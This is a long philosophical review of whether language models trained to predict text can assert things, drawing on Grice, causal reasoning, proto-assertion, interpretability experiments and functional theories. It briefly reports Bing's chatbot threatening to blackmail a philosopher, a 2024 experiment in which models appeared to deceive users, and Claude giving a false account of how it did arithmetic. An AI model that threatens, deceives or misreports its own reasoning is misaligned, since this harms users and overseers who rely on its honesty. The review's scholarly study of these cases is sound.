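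The same premise is also the easiest to doubt. Suppose a museum employs a clerk to tell visitors when it closes. Her goal came from her employer, but she certainly asserts that the museum closes at five. A Kantian can reply that she took the job and could leave it, so she has made the goal her own. That seems right, but then a goal's origin doesn't determine whose goal it is. We would have to ask whether a model can make a goal its own, and calling it an artefact doesn't answer that.

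Piwek thinks it is too convenient to deny that chatbots are speakers just by saying that they have no goals. Post-training arguably gives them implicit goals, such as following instructions and avoiding inappropriate replies, and a prompt may add others. A Kantian could accept this and still say that chatbots have these goals only in the sense that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees. So the disagreement is partly about what it takes to have a goal, and more facts about the training objective won't resolve it.

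### Intentions about other minds

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, avoids this dispute by taking no position on whether models have intentions. Tiehen argues that they can't have intentions *about mental states*, which Grice's conditions require. The argument is as follows:

1. Nothing can learn causal relations from purely statistical data unless it starts with some causal assumptions, and language models start with none. So they don't understand causation.
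2. A theory of mind, which is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing mental states, is a causal theory. So language models don't have one.
3. Performing a speech act requires intentions about a hearer's mental states, which nothing without a theory of mind can have. So language models perform no speech acts.

The claim about causation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia in Spain for the years 1600 to 1836. A day was 71% more likely to be rainy when the church had held prayers for rain within the past month. Perhaps the prayers worked. The economists who studied the records think instead that droughts made people pray, and that in that region droughts also tended to be followed by rain. If they are right, then:

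P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain)

The first part means that someone who sees people praying has reason to expect rain. In the second part, "do" marks an intervention. If someone gets the church to pray regardless of the recent weather, that doesn't make rain more likely. The records alone fit both explanations. Pearl describes a "ladder of causation", with observed associations on the bottom rung, interventions on the next, and counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened, at the top. We can't answer questions from the higher rungs using only data from the bottom one.

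To show why a theory of mind needs causation, Tiehen imagines a simple theory in which bodily damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety and anxiety causes nail-biting. Someone who had never heard of pain or anxiety could learn what they are from their places in this causal chain, but only if they already understood "causes". Tiehen acknowledges but sets aside a rival account, in which people understand others by using their own minds to simulate them.

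Tiehen is willing to weaken the requirements on assertion considerably. He grants that a model can utter "It is raining" with its ordinary meaning, and that perhaps it needs only an "objective" where Grice requires an intention, as the philosophers Mitchell Green and Jan Michel have proposed. The trained model itself would have to pursue this objective, and it need not pursue the one it was trained on. But Tiehen argues that no such weakening helps as long as a speaker must aim to make a hearer believe something and to have the hearer recognize that aim. He admits that his argument may not apply if a speaker can assert something by expressing a belief, without having any idea of what beliefs are.

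Only the claim about causation concerns training, and it is more about the training data than the objective. Tiehen also applies it to image classifiers, which don't predict tokens. A model that learned to fill gaps in the Murcia records would face the same limit as one that learned to predict the next entry. Tiehen accepts that people could get around this limit by building a causal model into an AI system, and such a system might still produce its sentences one token at a time.

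### Whether text can teach causation

Tiehen cites an interview as evidence that Pearl extends the limit to language models. But when Mackenzie (2023) asked about ChatGPT and GPT-4 in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Pearl said he had needed to reconsider his proof because he had overlooked the possibility that training texts contain causal information. The restrictions of the ladder, he said, "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He had asked ChatGPT about a firing squad in which two riflemen fire on a captain's signal and either shot would kill the prisoner. After some prompting, it correctly answered that the prisoner would still have died if one rifleman had not fired.

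In the Murcia example, a system trained only on the church records couldn't find out whether prayer brings rain. A chatbot's training texts may also include the economists' explanation of those records and a great deal of other writing about droughts. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues more generally that scientific writing is full of causal claims by people who understand causes, so its patterns follow real causal structure. It cites a 2023 evaluation in which GPT-4 did much better than chance at identifying which of two things causes the other.

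Pearl's view of ChatGPT also gives Tiehen some support. He thought that it had no causal model of its own, and that someone who asked it about inoculations in a problem with the same structure as the firing squad would have to prompt it again from scratch. But this claim is weaker than the one Tiehen needs, because it is about one system in 2023. Later systems might do better, whereas an impossibility proof would have covered them too.

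*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) defends a position closer to Tiehen's. It argues that a model trained only on passive observations can't truly reason about interventions or counterfactuals, and that it produces convincing causal talk because it has learned how people tell causal stories. But this assumes that text belongs on the bottom rung, which Pearl had come to doubt. A model passively receives a sentence such as "The prayers made no difference", but the sentence is about an intervention.

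There is also some experimental evidence. Suppose a plant's height depends on how much water it gets and on its own unmeasured vigour. To work out how tall it would have been with twice the water, one must infer its vigour from its actual height, then keep the vigour fixed while changing the water. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) reports that language models can solve problems with this structure from examples in the prompt. It also shows that solving them is equivalent to transforming the observations in the prompt in a certain way. A sceptic may conclude that the model only manipulates data, but the same is true of a statistician who solves the problem on paper.

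Pietsch (2026) suggests in *Words as Difference Makers* how ordinary next-token training could uncover causes. Experimenters find causes by changing one circumstance, keeping the others fixed and seeing whether the result changes. A model trained on a very large and varied collection of texts can do something similar by learning which changes in the earlier words make a difference to what comes next. One objection is that in the Murcia records the word "prayer" makes a difference to whether "rain" follows, even though praying doesn't cause rain. But Pietsch claims only that the structure a model finds in text matches the world if the texts are well chosen, and the Murcia records on their own wouldn't be.

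The more recent *CausalNTP* (2026) describes a version of next-token training for an artificial test world. The training is meant to make a model's prediction of a quantity depend only on that quantity's direct causes. If it does, next-token prediction does not prevent a model from learning causal relations. However, the method relies on specially prepared causal data, which fits Pearl's view that a system needs causal assumptions to reach causal conclusions.

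Many assistant models also undergo reinforcement learning, so they don't learn only from passive data. Pearl agreed that reinforcement learning trains a machine on interventions, and put it at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program trained this way can learn that one move works better than another, but it can't infer anything about a third move it hasn't tried.

So Tiehen's causal premise fails as a general proof about models that learn from text, although particular models may still understand causation badly. Tiehen could still claim that a model learns only how people use the word "cause". He says much the same about mental states when discussing theory of mind tests. On questions about what one person thinks another person thinks, nested through six levels, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and human adults 82%. Tiehen replies that pain is hidden but the word "pain" is visible on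 the page, so a model can learn which words go with it without inferring an unseen cause.

This is a reasonable alternative explanation of the test results. But the argument then depends on whether learning how people write about causes and minds can amount to understanding them. Pearl's proof doesn't settle that question, which is close to the one Bender and Koller raised about form and meaning.

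Tiehen's second reason for doubt is that models that understood minds would constantly use this understanding to get what they want, by pleading, threatening, lying and asking questions. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail him, but it took no further action. The absence of such behaviour is only weak evidence that models don't understand minds, because developers train assistant models not to threaten or deceive people. A model may also fail to use what it represents. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) found signs that all six models tested represented whether people sharing their work wanted recognition or criticism, but three didn't act on this by default.

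Tiehen acknowledges the relevance of a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, in which models appeared to try to deceive users. If they did, this would also count against Gubelmann, because we could then distinguish false answers a model gave by mistake from those it gave on purpose.

### Meeting the conditions in part

Williams and Bayne think the objections about understanding, attitudes and mindreading show that chatbots only partly meet the conditions on assertion. They compare chatbots with small children. When a toddler's father asks what she did today and she answers "zoo!", it is hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo, since she may have only a confused idea of what a zoo is and little grasp of what he believes. Williams and Bayne call her a *proto-asserter*. She is on the way to asserting, just as a child who takes a few unsteady steps is on the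 way to walking. They put chatbots in this category too, though because of a different mix of strengths and weaknesses.

A system that has only processed text might partly understand "red" without having seen the color, as blind people do by knowing how the word relates to others. Concepts such as addition or infinity depend much less on the senses. Williams and Bayne add that many leading chatbots now process images and sound as well as text.

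We hesitate to say whether animals have beliefs or whether delusions are beliefs, and many philosophers think that some of these cases actually fall between belief and non-belief. A model's internal states might similarly play some of the roles of a belief or an intention, but not all of them. Williams and Bayne cite experiments that suggest this, but leave the question open.

*Mindreading.* In 2024 Williams and Bayne thought that language models reasoned about other people's mental states unreliably at best. But children under three arguably can't think about intentions concerning beliefs, and even adults often get by in conversation with cruder methods, such as rules of thumb that don't require them to represent anyone's mental states. They suggest that some sensitivity to what the audience knows and needs may be enough for proto-assertion. Piwek points out that Grice himself didn't want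 to fill "all our talking life with armies of complicated psychological occurrences".

The point about adults weakens Grice's account more than it supports the claim that chatbots assert things. If people often assert things without the full set of intentions, a missing intention doesn't prove that a model asserts nothing. But the model may also lack whatever simpler thing people have instead. Infants who can't meet Grice's conditions still change how they point according to what their partner knows. A critic can accept a much lower standard based on cases like this and still doubt that a chatbot meets it.

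Green and Michel object that assertion, like promising or betting, doesn't come in degrees. One can't half bet on a horse, for example. Williams and Bayne can partly accept this, because they hold that a proto-asserter isn't yet an asserter, just as toddling isn't yet walking. Their view is therefore compatible with the conclusion that today's chatbots assert nothing in the full sense, but they reject the inference that chatbots are no closer to asserting than a calculator is. Tiehen suggests combining the two positions, so that full assertion requires Grice's intentions and proto-assertion requires only the expression of a belief.

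### ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) go much further than Williams and Bayne. Their "Whole Hog Thesis", quoted by Stone and Stojnić, is that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans". On this view, it asserts, asks and commands, and its words reflect what it knows, believes and wants.

According to Stone and Stojnić, the argument starts from how people deal with chatbots. Someone who asks ChatGPT to find a summer camp thinks that it has understood the request, knows about some camps and is trying to help. These attributions support one another and together make sense of its replies. Cappelen and Dever think the attributions are reliable enough that philosophers should be very cautious about rejecting them. If a theory implies that ChatGPT has no intentions, the theory may be wrong, since philosophers developed it with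 only humans in mind. In an earlier book, which Williams and Bayne quote, Cappelen and Dever call current theories of assertion "parochial" and "too anthropocentric".

Cappelen and Dever also answer the worry that a chatbot's states can't be about anything. According to externalism, what a thought is about depends partly on how the thinker is connected to the world. They suggest that a machine may be connected to the world through its design, its training data, its error signals and even its loss function, so their case for meaning rests partly on the training objective.

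These attributions may not be reliable. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum found that people felt they were talking to a sympathetic listener when they used ELIZA, a program that mostly turned their own words into questions. Amanda Guinzburg naturally assumed that ChatGPT had read her essays, so she expected it to know what was in them, but it didn't. Cappelen and Dever could reply that people also bluff about what they have read, and that we can catch someone bluffing only if they have claimed something. But attributions of belief are reliable only if they lead us to expect the right things, and Guinzburg's did not.

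Stone and Stojnić's main objection is that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions would be, or where exactly Grice went wrong. This gap is serious because either answer needs an explanation. If ChatGPT has the intentions that Grice described, then something in the system must aim to make the reader believe something and to have the reader recognize that aim, and we should be able to say what it is. If ChatGPT asserts without them, Grice's conditions are wrong and need replacing. Williams and Bayne similarly object that Cappelen and Dever's earlier book needed to develop a less human-centred theory of assertion and show that it is better than the existing ones, but did neither.

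### What "trained only to predict" adds

If a philosopher accepts Grice's conditions, learning that a base model was trained only to predict text gives her some reason to doubt that it makes assertions. Its training didn't reward it for changing what readers believe, so she has less reason to expect an intention to inform than if it had. She should also give less weight to how much its sentences look like assertions, because it learned from sentences of that kind.

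Someone who doubts that the model asserts anything would need a further premise to deny it, namely that learning to predict text can never give a network intentions about a reader. Gubelmann and Tiehen don't establish this premise, because neither argument depends on prediction. An assistant model also isn't trained only to predict text. The skeptic would need to know whether training on ratings and checked results has produced anything that works like an intention to inform, and she can't learn that from the name of the objective.

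Externalists have to take a model's history more seriously, because on their view two systems with identical weights might have thoughts about different things, or one might have no thoughts about Madrid at all. But they need only ask whether training connected the model to Madrid. If texts by people who had been there can provide that connection, they can do so whether the model learned to predict the next word or to fill in missing ones.

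## What researchers find inside models trained to predict text

Researchers can study what a network learned by examining it after training. They can't determine this from the name of its training objective. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. If the model had learned only word statistics, its activations would carry information only about which words tend to go together. Researchers can test whether this is the case by reading information from the activations and by changing them.

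### Reading and changing activations

Researchers often read activations by training a probe, a small program that predicts some fact from them, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner explain that to find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output. For example, erasing the information about singular and plural makes a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects, which is strong evidence that the model relied on that information.

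In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) show that a probe can be misleading. They gave several assistant models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. They then used a probe to predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe did fairly well on some models, scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 out of 1 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced these activations with those from another prompt, which had led to a different animal. If the activations had determined the choice, the model should have switched to the other animal, but it did so in fewer than 10% of cases.

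*Before the Choice* (2026) lists several reasons why a probe might find such a signal. The model may encode how things are related, it may have computed what follows from the prompt, or the probe may have learned to reconstruct the answer itself. For example, if a story begins in a forest, a probe could learn to predict "fox" from the activations for "forest", even if the model hasn't selected an animal.

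### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an assistant model made by Anthropic, looks for a rhyme before it gets to the last word of a line, even though it produces the line one token at a time. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

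To trace how the model got there, they built a second network that approximately reproduces its activations using 30 million features. Many of these features respond to one recognisable concept, such as a word or a rhyming sound. At the line break, before the second line began, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The researchers then changed the activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line often ended in "habit", and the words before it changed too. The change only worked at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they added the features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point, and the model ended the line with the added word 70% of the time.

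Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, and they say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They offer the rabbit example only as proof that planning sometimes happens.

Next-token prediction can itself reward looking ahead. In an online discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of this work, one of the researchers gives the example of a model asked what to call someone who studies the stars. To give "An" a high probability at the start of "An astronomer", the model has to anticipate that the next word will begin with a vowel.

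Hanna and Ameisen tested how five Qwen-3 assistant models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, choose between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should produce "an", because the word that follows it is "accountant". The largest model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always produced "a". Suppressing the features for words like "accountant" made "an" less likely where a model had been right, and strengthening them fivefold made it more likely where a model had been wrong. The base versions did slightly better than the assistant versions, so models don't need post-training to get this right.

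Researchers disagree about how often models plan a whole line of verse. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to the assistant version of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as part of a plan only if it promoted a later word and if suppressing it early on both removed that word and changed the words in between. No feature passed this test. The features for "habit" mattered only just before the model produced the word, so it seems not to have planned the rhyme in advance.

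The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. Of 60 programming tasks that the assistant version had solved, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. The base version solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, the base version's features promoted parts of two formulas. When the researchers suppressed the features for the wrong formula, the model produced the right one. They conclude that post-training improves planning but doesn't create it.

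*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) found planning in all 23 models tested, which included base and assistant versions with 1 to 32 billion weights. For pairs of rhyme sounds, the researchers averaged the activations at the end of first lines with each sound and took the difference between the two averages. They then added this difference to the activations at the end of a new first line. Gemma 2 9B had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

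Maar and colleagues also tested whether the middle of a line sets up its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model complete what was left. Every model produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, even with no line left to rhyme with. Assistant models generally did better than base models on these measures.

These results are less conclusive than they look, because the effect depends on where researchers change the activations. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied 14 models from three families. In the largest models, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. But replacing the activations there changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, which switched to the new rhyme 63% of the time at the most effective layer. Most of the other models changed their rhyme only when Ma and Rui replaced the activations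 at the last word of the first line. That may simply have changed the word the model had to rhyme with, for example from "fright" to "fear", which would change the rhyme even if the model hadn't planned one.

The test with the deleted first line partly addresses this worry, since it suggests that the words in the middle of a line do lead towards its end. However, Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of this in Qwen-3 models. When they changed the rhyme features, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it didn't make it any easier to reach. The studies measured this differently, which may explain the disagreement. So far, it seems that some models select a rhyme in advance and write towards it, and that larger models do so more than smaller ones.

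The Claude experiment refutes the claim that a model never represents anything beyond the next token, but it is much weaker evidence for a communicative intention. A plan to end a line with "rabbit" is about a word, whereas Grice's conditions on assertion concern what a hearer comes to believe and why. Someone making up nonsense rhymes alone also plans ahead, without telling anyone anything. It's also unclear whether the model's plan involved the commitment to "rabbit" that many philosophers think an intention requires, because the features for "habit" were active at the same time.

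The training objective may affect how much a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that next-token training does little to encourage planning far ahead, because if the model fails to predict "an", the training program supplies "an" anyway. In reinforcement learning on its own replies, a model has to continue from whatever it wrote, so bad planning hurts its performance more. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it.

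### Tracking truth

If a model represents some statements as true and others as false, that is closer to belief than planning a rhyme is. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that base models from Meta's Llama family distinguish simple true statements from false ones, such as claims about which country a city is in. True and false statements differed along a consistent direction in the models' activations. When they shifted the activations along this direction, the model treated false statements as true, or true ones as false.

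Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann doubted earlier probes for truth. They found that probes trained on plain statements could fail on statements with "not" added. They also argued that a probe might detect a property that usually accompanies truth, such as being widely believed. Information about what people say, true or not, is obviously useful for predicting text.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Features for Texas were active while it produced the answer. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the model had only stored a sentence about Dallas and Austin, although the researchers also found a shortcut that led directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".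 The experiment shows that a representation of Texas can guide an answer, but not that Claude was trying to tell anyone about Texas.

*Are language models rational?* argues that even an accurate representation of the world may not be a belief, because beliefs, unlike imaginings, are supposed to be true. A base model's representations are only supposed to help it predict the training texts. If a simple but inaccurate picture of the world made those texts easiest to predict, a base model that learned that picture would have learned what it was supposed to learn. So the paper concludes that a base model's representations aren't beliefs, whether or not they are true.

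According to the paper, post-training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, training may keep some of the model's representations because they help it to be truthful. Truth then becomes part of the standard for those representations, and they can count as beliefs. The paper's argument is one of the few that depend on a model being trained *only* to predict text, so it doesn't apply to assistant models whose training rewarded truthfulness.

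The argument assumes that the standard for judging a representation comes from what training selected it for. But natural selection favoured accurate mental states in people only because they helped people reproduce. Defenders of the argument therefore have to explain why accuracy that serves reproduction is enough for belief but accuracy that serves prediction isn't.

### Modelling the writer

What people write depends on their beliefs and aims, so a model might predict text better by inferring them. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that models sometimes form rough, partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these influence the text the models generate much as a writer's own intentions would.

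Andreas illustrates this with a small network trained to predict 10,000 documents from an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of claims, some believed another, and some believed both sets, including the contradictions. The documents didn't name their authors. Partway through a document, a probe could still identify the kind of author from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. Andreas then set the network's starting activations to the average for authors of the first kind, and 89% of the time it produced claims that those authors believed.

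He also discusses a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues, who trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. Although the network was not given any star ratings, one of its units came to indicate whether a review was favourable, and this unit predicted whether the rating was high or low with 92% accuracy. By fixing the unit at a high or low value, the researchers could make the network write praise or complaints. Both networks were much simpler than current models and were trained only to predict. Kwon found similar signs in newer models. All six models tested in *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) seemed to represent whether people sharing their work wanted recognition or criticism.

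Representing an intention doesn't require having it. A crime novelist has to remember that the murderer intends to deceive the police, and this affects everything the murderer says, but the novelist isn't trying to deceive the police. In the same way, a network might represent an angry reviewer's intention to warn people about a pair of trousers, and write an angry review as a result, without intending to warn anyone.

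Andreas claims only that the encyclopedia network can be made to act like one of the encyclopedia's authors. He doesn't think the network as a whole has communicative intentions, because it contradicts itself from one document to the next. He also points out that a model generating text doesn't start with any particular beliefs. If it samples the words "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient", it has to continue as someone who believes in sentient rutabagas would. A person who wrote those words would usually have held the belief already.

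The comparison with the novelist fits assistant models less well. The novelist's murderer speaks to an imaginary detective, but when a chatbot writes as a helpful assistant, its words go to a real user. Suppose the chatbot represents the assistant as wanting to tell the user when the museum closes, and this representation determines what it writes. That is closer to an intention to inform her than anything in the encyclopedia experiment. Andreas accepts that models that simulate an agent have goals, but only in the sense that a robot's planning software does.

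The evidence that a system intends to inform a user would be stronger if its replies depended on what she comes to believe. For example, it might rephrase its answer when she misunderstands and stop explaining once she knows. If it no longer did this when researchers suppressed its representation of her beliefs, there would be good reason to think the representation was guiding an attempt to inform her. A sceptic could still say that the system was only imitating a helpful assistant, but would then have to explain what else a real attempt to inform someone involves.

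A model's own account of what it is doing is weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. Some of its internal features computed the rough size of the sum while others computed the last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the explanation it gave was the standard method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They think it learned to give such explanations by imitating the ones in its training texts, separately from learning to add.

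### What to do with a word

Some activations, which researchers call function vectors, represent what to do with a word rather than the word itself. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found separate groups of features for the word, the task of giving an opposite, and the language. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time. They had to make the synonym features about four times their normal strength, so the experiment shows what these features can do more clearly than what they usually do.

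The experiment counts against the view that a model merely continues familiar strings of words, because the same change worked in three languages. Changing the task while leaving the word alone is different from changing the force of an utterance while keeping its content, because finding a synonym is something one does with a word's meaning. A person can do it for a crossword without asserting anything.

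A closer parallel to force would be a representation that explains why a model corrects a false sentence about closing times but leaves the same sentence alone in a story. If researchers could switch that representation without changing how the model interprets the sentence, this would show that the model distinguishes the two uses. Whether the model was asserting the sentence in one of them would still depend on what assertion requires.

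### Training by prediction, by feedback or by both

People who argue from the training objective assume that it affects what happens inside a network. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Yang, Yu and colleagues trained three tiny networks of the same design on an artificial language. One learned to predict the next word, another learned from examples labelled correct or incorrect to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and the third learned to do both. "Feedback" here means these labels, not the human ratings that developers use to train assistant models.

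All three networks learned their tasks. The prediction network generated grammatical sentences 91% of the time, the feedback network classified every test sentence correctly, and the combined network scored 96% and 97% on the two tasks. Yang and colleagues then compared which items each network represented as similar. The prediction and feedback networks had little in common, with a correlation of about 0.08 in each of their two hidden layers. The combined network correlated more strongly with the feedback network (0.36 and 0.54) than with the prediction network (0.30 and 0.27).

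So what a network learns to do can greatly affect how it represents the same language, although the networks' training examples also differed somewhat. This gives critics some reason to care about the objective. But drawing conclusions about assistant models from their origins as next-token predictors is also risky, because the network with two objectives was not simply a prediction network with an extra skill.

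The study also compared the networks with 102 adults who learned the language over seven days by judging sentences and getting feedback on their answers. The researchers recorded the learners' brain activity on the first day, and the patterns the learners had in common matched the prediction network best. Someone who knew only how the learners were taught might have expected the feedback network to match best. The feedback network was more useful for predicting which learners would do well on new sentences at the end of the week. None of the networks was rewarded for informing anyone, so the study does not show what that kind of training would produce.

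## If force depends on what an output is for

If asserting requires an intention, a model's training objective is only evidence about whether the model has one. Some philosophers instead explain assertion by what utterances of that kind are for. On most of these views, what a thing is for depends on its history, and a language model's history is largely its training. The objective could then be part of what determines whether an output is an assertion, so the next-token prediction argument is most likely to succeed on these views.

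### What assertions are for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, not because they made noise, so pumping is the heart's selected function. In *The Function of Assertion and Social Norms*, Graham (2019) says that a thing has a function in a system if it has an effect there that benefits the system, and it persists because of that benefit. Natural selection is only one way for this to happen. Graham still ties his shoes the way he learned as a child because it keeps working, so that habit has a function too.

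A thing can have a function even when it fails to perform it. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives the example of the eyeblink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. This helps a theory of assertion, because false assertions are still assertions.

Graham begins his account of what assertions are for with a thought experiment by the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, in which Martians' reports about things out of the hearer's sight are always false. Any Martian who checked would soon stop relying on them. Graham adds that speakers make reports largely to influence what hearers believe, so once nobody believed the reports, speakers would have little reason to make them. The practice survives only if hearers get true information often enough, which need not be most of the time. Graham concludes that the function of assertion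 is to give hearers true beliefs. Millikan had said much the same about the declarative sentence, the grammatical form people typically use to assert things.

### The requirement of a descriptive function

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that a system can assert only if its outputs have descriptive functions and those it interacts with can sanction it. The sanction requirement is a matter for rule-based theories.

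Millikan explains what "descriptive" means with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A grocery list can be a shopping list of what to buy or an inventory of what the shopper has bought. Suppose the list includes eggs but there are none in the bag. The mistake is in the bag if the list is a shopping list, but in the list if it is an inventory. Only the inventory has a descriptive function, because it is supposed to match how things are.

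According to Butlin and Viebahn, base models don't meet this requirement, but models tuned for correctness or "groundedness" may. In Williams and Bayne's account of this reasoning, a base model's outputs may function merely to be statistically probable, but the right further training can give a model the function of producing true or informative sentences.

One can defend the argument's second premise without mentioning beliefs, intentions or understanding if force depends on what an output is for. If a model can assert something only with outputs that are supposed to be true, and training selected its outputs only for being likely, then it can't assert anything.

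### Likely and true

A small example with invented numbers shows how likely and true can come apart. Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" occur many times in a corpus, always in passages that give no clue to what comes next. In 70% of them the next word is "Sydney", which is a popular error, and in 30% it is "Canberra", which is correct. The average loss depends on how a model divides its probability between the two:

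| Probability of "Sydney" | Probability of "Canberra" | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.611 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.23 |

The last figure is 0.7 × 4.605 + 0.3 × 0.010. The loss is lowest when the model assigns the error a probability of 0.7, and highest of the four for the model that assigns "Canberra" a probability of 0.99. Training that started from this last model would make "Canberra" less likely until its probability fell to 0.3. The resulting model would be optimal by the standard of its training, even though it would produce the false sentence in seven out of ten draws.

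*Truthful AI* (2021) described this problem in GPT-3, which tended to repeat falsehoods that sound plausible to people. It suggested that GPT-3 probably did so because it was good at its training objective, in which case making the model larger wouldn't solve the problem.

Real texts usually give clues. After the opening lines of an atlas, a good base model will give "Canberra" a high probability because atlases rarely get capitals wrong. But it does this to match atlases, and after the opening lines of a chat among confused tourists, it should favour "Sydney".

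Training can also favour correct answers more than their frequency in the data would predict. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The test compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong ones that the error-generating program could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights scored 59%, though smaller models did not favour correct solutions. When all the errors of a given type followed one false rule, a model of the same size scored 48.8%, slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter.

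Krestnikov found that training didn't filter out errors that were consistent or that the model could learn to predict. The one exception was a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in a problem, where the model slightly preferred the correct solutions. So a base model's preference for a true answer doesn't show that training selected the answer for being true, because the true answers may just have been more regular than the false ones.

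### When the likely answer is also the true one

Now suppose that 99% of the passages have "Canberra" and 1% have "Sydney". A model reaches the lowest possible loss, 0.056 nats, by giving "Canberra" a probability of 0.99. Training now pushes the model towards the truth, which might seem to give the model's sentence the function of being true.

Philosophers of biology have a similar problem with frogs, which snap at small, dark, flying things. Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) mentions Jerry Fodor's complaint that if all and only flies are small, dark, flying things, then catching flies and catching small, dark, flying things seem to be the same biological function.

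In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams (2025) uses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account of when a behaviour succeeds to analyse language models. Shea describes three processes that can stabilise a behaviour, or make it persist: natural selection can spread it through a population, it can help keep an individual alive, or an individual can learn it from feedback. The behaviour succeeds when it has the kind of result that explains why it persisted. For example, frogs kept snapping at small dark things because those things were flies, or were nutritious, not because they were small and dark. So a frog that swallows a small dark thing with no food in it has failed, even if this rarely happens.

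Next-token training makes a model more likely to produce whichever word comes next in the text, whether that is "Canberra" or "Sydney". Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to produce the word people would probably write. Williams argues that a base model has only the second task. If that is right, its sentences don't acquire a descriptive function when the likely word happens to be correct.

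Most texts give "Canberra" as Australia's capital because it is the capital and most of the people who wrote them wanted to get it right, so the truth partly explains what the model learned. A defender of the argument can reply that the truth affected training only through the text. This reply proves too much, because it would also apply to cases where human raters reward a true answer. There, the truth affects training only through their ratings. The same reply would apply to frogs, since the nutritional value of flies affected later generations only through how many offspring the frogs had.

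*Are language models rational?* makes a more useful distinction, between a corpus that happens to consist mostly of true text and one that developers chose for being true. It suggests that a model trained on the chosen corpus could have internal states that are supposed to be truthful. This is plausible. If developers delete passages containing "Sydney is the capital of Australia" because that sentence is false, its falsity explains why the model rarely produces it. Yet the loss formula and the training program would be the same for both corpora. On a theory based on selected functions, then, knowing that a model was trained only on next-token prediction doesn't quite settle what its outputs are for, because that also depends on how people selected the texts.

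### Parts with functions of their own

The main reply to Butlin and Viebahn's view of base models starts from the idea that selection for one overall result can give a system's parts more specific functions. Natural selection favoured animals that reproduced, but hearts are for pumping blood, because pumping is how they helped animals reproduce. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) uses the example of neurons in the visual part of the brain that respond to edges. Evolution selected these neurons for detecting edges, so if one fires when there is no edge, its firing is an error.

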